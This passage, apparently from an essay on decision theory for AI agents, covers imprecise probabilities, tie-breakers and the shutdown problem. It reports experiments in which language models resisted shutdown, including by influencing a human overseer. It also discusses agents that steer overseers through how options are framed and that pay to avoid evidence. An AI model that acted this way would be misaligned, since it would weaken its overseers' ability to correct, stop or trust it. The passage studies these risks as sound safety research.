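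The method worked in new grid worlds. On 1,000 test questions, the language model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, so it never chose an inferior option of either length. A model with ordinary training chose the long option every time.

In a further test, the models could resist shutdown by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary model did so in 91% of 100 cases, and the one trained for random choice in 47%. The reduction is large, but an agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance never accepts a loss to resist shutdown, and 47% is close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The model may have learned the random tie-breaker without learning the strict preference that is supposed to follow from it. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents trained this way satisfy Neutrality+.

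Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the proposal makes agents give up too much for safety. In the grid worlds, an agent that has learned to choose lengths at random presses the delay button only half the time, however many extra coins it could collect. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to that of someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay. Thornley would answer that the tax-dodger prefers to stay out of jail and the agent has no such preference. But this doesn't address Thorstad's main complaint that a longer working life is often valuable to the people the agent serves, and the agent ought to take that into account.

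Thorstad also doubts that gaps are needed. A dog may want to eat something it has found on a walk, but still prefer to drop it when told to. Likewise, a request to stop can change what an agent with complete preferences wants to do, either because it cares about respecting requests or because it treats them as evidence. Suppose a human is twice as likely to object to bet B if H is false. An objection would lower a precise agent's probability for H from 0.45 to about 0.29, and the agent would decline the bet. This supports the objector if the agent trusts the human's judgement and cares about the right things, but Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where it doesn't.

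The evidence that AI systems resist shutdown is also open to interpretation. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which three older models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept working on math problems after a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of cases. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. If confusing instructions cause much of the resistance, clearer ones may be a simpler remedy than giving agents unusual preferences. But the follow-up can't show what a more capable agent would do if it understood the instructions and had reasons to ignore them.

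### When the default is dangerous

Declining isn't always the safe choice, though it has been so far. Suppose H is now the proposition that a valve is leaking, and an agent can close the valve, which gains 80 if there is a leak and loses 10 if there isn't. Closing it is worth 30.5 at a probability of 0.45 and 62 at 0.8, but −1 at 0.1, so an agent with a status-quo tie-breaker leaves the valve open. If the valve had been closed to begin with, the same agent would have left it closed. Whoever sets the starting position, possibly an attacker, therefore controls what the agent does.

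Sometimes the status quo is unclear. For an agent driving a car at speed, doing nothing might mean holding the wheel steady, letting go of it or continuing along the planned route. A tie-breaker that favors the least intervention needs a rule for choosing among these options, and some of them would cause a crash.

Deferring to a human is dangerous when the human is absent, too slow, poorly informed or malicious. The robot that Benavoli and colleagues describe overrules a human it considers unreliable, which is dangerous if it has misjudged the human. A deferring tie-breaker has the opposite weakness, because it hands over the decision whether or not the human is reliable.

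A wide credal set may also lead an agent to ask too often. With an interval from 0.1 to 0.8, the agent refers to its overseer every bet on H whose possible win is between 0.25 and 9 times the possible loss. An overseer who receives thousands of these questions may start approving them unread. The agent could also influence the answer by how it describes the options, so the designer has to restrict what it tells the overseer as well as when it asks. Evidence that narrows the set would reduce the number of questions.

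Shutdown can be harmful too, for instance if a surgical robot stops halfway through an operation. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a suitably designed agent will obey shutdown instructions under certain conditions. One condition is that the agent is cautious, meaning that the expected utility is not negative if it is shut down. A designer who makes shutdown the default needs an agent that meets this condition at every stage of its work. The surgical robot would have to plan each step so that a human surgeon could safely take over.

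## How the match fares when evidence arrives

A precise Bayesian and a composite agent can agree about every bet they are offered before evidence arrives and still disagree afterward, because evidence may change a set of probabilities in ways it cannot change a single one. Premise 2 holds over time only if one prior yields the agent's choices both before and after it learns something.

### Updating a credal set

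A precise Bayesian learns by *conditionalization*. When she learns E, her new probability for any proposition is her old probability for it given E. The usual rule for credal sets is to conditionalize each member on E, and the resulting functions form the new set.

If a tie-breaker follows one member of the set and updates that member along with the others, the agent goes on choosing as a precise Bayesian with that prior would. The match breaks if the agent chooses a member again after each update. Suppose it always acts on the midpoint of its current interval for H, and it learns something that is twice as likely if H is true. The interval moves from 0.1–0.8 to about 0.18–0.89, which has a midpoint of 0.54. A Bayesian who started at the original midpoint, 0.45, moves to 0.62. She would now pay $58 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, but the agent would not.

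### Evidence that narrows the interval

Suppose the stranger returns each object to the bag before drawing again, and H always concerns the next draw. Each member of the credal set starts with a prior equivalent to 15 earlier draws, of which between 1.5 and 12 were toothpaste, so the initial probabilities of H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent then watches 160 draws, and 72 are toothpaste. The lowest probability becomes (1.5 + 72)/175 = 0.42, and the highest becomes (12 + 72)/175 = 0.48.

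The member that began at 0.45 is still at 0.45 after the draws, since (6.75 + 72)/175 = 0.45. A precise agent with this prior still values bet B, which wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise, at 1.25, so it makes the same choice. Its opinion is now more resilient, since ten tubes of toothpaste in a row would raise it only to 0.48, whereas before the draws they would have raised it to 0.67. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) connects such cases with Karl Popper's "paradox of ideal evidence", in which a large body of evidence leaves a precise probability unchanged.

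The cautious imprecise agent does switch from declining bet B to accepting it, because the bet's lowest expected value rises from −7.5 to 0.5.

A precise Bayesian who began at 0.3 with the same weight of 15 draws would also decline this bet at first, then move to about 0.44 and accept it. But she would have accepted the mirror-image bet A from the start, while the cautious agent declines A before the draws and accepts it afterwards, when A's lowest value is 3.

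An unusual utility function doesn't let a Bayesian match the cautious agent's choices. Suppose each bet is offered separately, and let a be the utility she gains by winning 15 and b the utility she loses by losing 10. If H has probability p, bet B is worth pa − (1 − p)b to her and bet A is worth (1 − p)a − pb. These add up to a − b, whatever p is. If she declines both bets before the draws, a − b cannot be positive, and if she accepts both afterwards, it cannot be negative. She could therefore make all four choices only if each were an exact tie, which a small bonus would break. The cautious agent, by contrast, would still decline A before the draws with a bonus of almost 5, and B with a bonus of almost 7.5. An objector who imitates the agent by charging for each act would have to cut the charge from 0.35 to 0.03 times the difference between the payoffs, even though the agent's aims have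 not changed.

How quickly the agent's caution fades depends on which functions the designer puts in the set. If one member assigned every draw a 10% chance of toothpaste whatever the earlier draws, the lower limit would stay at 0.1 and the agent would decline bet B forever. Peden and colleagues discuss this problem, known as *inertia*. In the extreme case, an agent whose set contains every opinion about a coin still gives heads an interval from 0 to 1 after 100 heads in a row. They also examine a rule called Alpha Cut, which drops any member that assigned the evidence too low a probability compared with the member that assigned it the highest. With the cut-off they use, one head raises the extreme agent's lower limit from 0 to 0.75, but another 199 heads don't raise it further.

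### Evidence that widens the interval

Evidence can also make a credal set less definite, which statisticians call *dilation*. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, retells an example from the philosopher Roger White that suits H. Jack has a fair coin and knows whether H is true. He paints over both faces, then writes the true one of "H" and "not H" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. When the coin lands, the agent sees the writing but not which side it is on. If "H" is showing, either the coin landed heads and H is true, or it landed tails and H is false. So the agent learns whether "heads" and H have the same truth value.

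Before the toss, heads has a probability of 0.5 and is independent of H under every member. A bet that wins 6 on heads and loses 4 on tails therefore has an expected value of 1 under every member, so the agent must accept it.

Now suppose the writing shows that heads and H agree. A member that gave H probability p gave heads and H together probability 0.5p, and gave agreement probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Its new probability for heads is therefore 0.5p / 0.5 = p. If the writing shows that heads and H disagree, its new probability for heads is 1 − p by the same reasoning.

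| The agent learns | Probability of heads | Value of the bet | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 1 | accepts |
| Heads and H agree | 0.1 to 0.8 | −3 to 4 | declines |
| Heads and H disagree | 0.2 to 0.9 | −2 to 5 | declines |

No precise Bayesian who conditionalizes chooses like this. Let V be the utility she would gain by betting instead of declining. By the law of total expectation,

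E(V) = P(agree) × E(V given agree) + P(disagree) × E(V given disagree).

If she declines after both announcements, neither conditional expectation is positive. E(V) is an average of the two, so it isn't positive either, and she is at most indifferent about accepting beforehand. The composite agent, however, would accept beforehand even if it had to pay a fee of 0.9.

The proof holds whether or not the Bayesian considers the coin fair or independent of H, and for any utility function that depends only on outcomes. A Bayesian who gives H a probability of 0.1 declines after "agree", and one who gives it 0.8 declines after "disagree", so each of the agent's refusals matches that of some Bayesian. But the objector would need to know the announcement before choosing the prior.

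### The best plan and the best choice

The cautious agent's refusals are expensive by its own standards. Before the toss, there are four plans for using the announcement:

| Plan | Expected value if H has probability p | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet after either announcement | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only after "agree" | 5p − 2 | −1.5 |
| Bet only after "disagree" | 3 − 5p | −1 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

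Under every member of the set, betting after either announcement is better by 1 than never betting. Yet an agent that waits and then applies its cautious tie-breaker never bets.

A precise Bayesian cannot get into this position, because her best plan combines her best choices after each possible observation. *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* (Augustin 2003) shows that this equivalence fails for maximin with imprecise priors, where the best choice after updating may differ from the choice in the best plan.

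Augustin's simplest case is an agent whose set contains every possible prior. In the earlier urn example, this agent sees a ball and guesses which of two urns it came from. Whatever the ball's colour, the updated set still contains every prior, so the agent ignores the colour. Its most cautious choice is to guess urn 1 with probability 5/8, which gives an expected loss of 3.75 whichever urn the ball came from. The best plan made in advance uses the colour and has an expected loss of about 2.18.

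The difference arises because an agent that waits can guard against a different prior after each observation. After "agree", the cautious agent worries that H has a probability of 0.1, and after "disagree", it worries that the probability is 0.8. An agent that plans in advance has to guard against only one prior at a time, and no single prior gives H a probability of 0.1 after "agree" and 0.8 after "disagree".

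Augustin thinks there are sound arguments both for judging a plan as a whole and for judging only by what has actually been observed, and leaves the question open, but a designer has to settle it. An agent that sticks to its advance plan will bet after either announcement, but planning in advance takes more computation. With two acts and 20 possible observations, there are over a million plans to compare, while an agent that waits for the observation chooses once between two acts.

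### Paying not to know

If the cautious agent can foresee its own choices but cannot bind itself to a plan, it will give up anything less than 1 to bet before the announcement. Betting now is worth 1 under every member, and listening first is worth 0, because the agent would then decline the bet.

The statistician I. J. Good proved that a precise Bayesian never pays to avoid free evidence. After seeing the evidence, she can still choose whatever she would have chosen without it, and she will switch only to something she then considers at least as good, so she expects to do no worse. In the coin example, a Bayesian who gives H a probability of 0.1 would pay up to 1.5 to listen, since she could decline the bet after "agree" and take it after "disagree", when it is worth 5.

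Molinari explains that maximality on its own permits paying to avoid the evidence but does not require it. After either announcement, both betting and declining are permissible, so an agent without a tie-breaker cannot predict which it will do if it listens. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have shown that, under a sequential version of maximality, accepting free evidence is always permissible too. A cautious tie-breaker removes this option, because the agent can predict that it will decline the bet. With a reckless tie-breaker, the agent would bet after either announcement and would lose nothing by listening.

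Molinari also proposes another sense in which an agent may value evidence: it defers to the opinions it would have if it were better informed. Molinari proves that imprecise agents can do this, given a suitably weak principle of deference. This answers the charge that they have no respect for evidence, but an agent that defers in this sense may still pay to leave a report unread.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, prove that the problem extends well beyond maximin. Their proof covers any agent with complete preferences that would rather bet on a coin than on a proposition like H, and rather bet against the coin than against H. The worst-case agent, for example, values a $100 ticket on tails at $50 and a ticket against H at only $20. If the agent is told that heads and H agree, the two tickets pay the same. If it is told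 that they disagree, the ticket on tails has a lowest value of $10, while the ticket against H keeps its lowest value of $20. So after either announcement, the agent will consider the ticket against H at least as good as the ticket on tails, which it now prefers.

Suppose the agent holds a ticket on tails that pays slightly less than $100, and can swap it for the ticket against H after the announcement. It foresees that it would swap if it heard the announcement, and now regards that as bad, so it pays a small fee to keep its ticket and hear nothing. It could have kept the ticket for free by listening and refusing to swap. Elga and Gustafsson conclude that if falling for money pumps is irrational, so is caring about ambiguity, though they acknowledge that many philosophers dispute this test of rationality.

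They set aside agents for whom ambiguity matters only when everything else is exactly balanced, because some expected-utility maximizers behave the same way. The composite agent doesn't belong in this category, even though it has a tie-breaker, because its "ties" are gaps rather than exact balances. It would choose the coin ticket over the ticket on H even if the ticket on H came with a $39 bonus.

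Whether diverging from a precise Bayesian is a benefit therefore depends on the evidence. An agent that leaves things alone after seeing three objects and acts after seeing 160 more has a good reason for its caution. The refusals after Jack's toss are harder to defend. The agent is at least consistent, because once it knows that heads and H agree, a bet on heads is a bet on H, and it treats the two alike. But Jack's offer stands however the coin lands, and the policy of declining it loses expected value according to every member of the set. Declining would be wise if Jack could withdraw the offer after seeing the coin, because the offer itself would then be evidence.

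For a designer, the incentive to avoid information is the worse fault, because operators want an agent to read its test results. Deferring to a human can remove this incentive. If the agent asks someone who knows how the coin landed, that person will allow the bet only on heads, so listening and asking is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 under every member.

### A betting contest

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024), in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, used simulations to compare how precise and imprecise agents perform while they are still learning. Each player played 1,000 games with a coin of unknown bias. In each game, it saw four tosses and could then bet on the fifth, and it remembered all earlier tosses. A random number δ between 0 and 1 set the odds. A bet on heads won 1 − δ or lost δ, a bet on tails won δ or lost 1 − δ, and abstaining paid nothing. The simulations used coins whose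 chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

The precise player started with a flat prior, under which every bias is equally likely, and maximized expected winnings. The imprecise players used nine different decision rules. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* reports that the precise player earned significantly more on average. Some imprecise players matched it on the less biased coins, but none beat it. The precise player was also the best at avoiding an overall loss, because the players that abstained had smaller winnings to cover their later losses.

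*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, a follow-up by Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), ran 1,000 tests for each coin and counted the players' choices. The maximin player abstained in about 77 of every 1,000 games, and the precise player never did. Another player, which considered all three options permissible in those games and chose among them at random, had by far the worst record of overall losses. It did much better with a tie-breaker that takes the option with the best possible expected payoff. This comparison used Dempster–Shafer updating instead of imprecise Bayesian updating, but the two methods gave almost identical results throughout. So for a fixed set of starting beliefs, the tie-breaker made a large difference.

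Peden and colleagues give an example of how the set itself costs money. Suppose eight of the first nine tosses land heads and δ is 0.7. The precise player's probability for heads is 9/11, or about 0.82, so it bets on heads. The imprecise players' interval still runs from 0.08 to 0.98. The most successful of them, the "Optimist", weights each option's best expected payoff at three quarters and its worst at one quarter, so it bets on tails.

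The Optimist's poor results are weaker evidence about imprecision than they seem, because they come from a prior that changes slowly with evidence, which a precise agent could also have. The members of the credal set start as if they had already seen 100 tosses, with between 1 and 99 heads, while the flat prior has the weight of only two tosses. The Optimist's rule amounts to betting on heads whenever δ is below the midpoint of its interval. After T tosses with k heads, that midpoint is (50 + k)/(100 + T), which is also the estimate of a precise Bayesian who starts as if she had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. She would make the same bets as the Optimist in every game. Radzvilas and colleagues note that badly chosen precise priors can do serious harm in this task.

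The maximin player's abstentions come from imprecision, but their number also depends on the members' weight of 100 tosses. The player abstains when δ falls inside its interval, whose width is 98/(100 + T). Adding up these widths over 1,000 games gives the 77 abstentions, nearly half of them in the first 100 games. If the members had a weight of two tosses instead, the interval could still start as 0.01 to 0.99, but its width would shrink as 1.96/(2 + T), and the player would abstain in only about three games.

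Radzvilas and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a designer can represent ignorance faithfully or learn quickly, but not both. A set of lightweight priors eases the dilemma for this task, since it starts just as wide and soon narrows. However, an agent with such priors may be too quick to trust a small or unrepresentative sample. These simulations could not test for that danger, because the coins' biases stayed fixed and the tosses were not manipulated.
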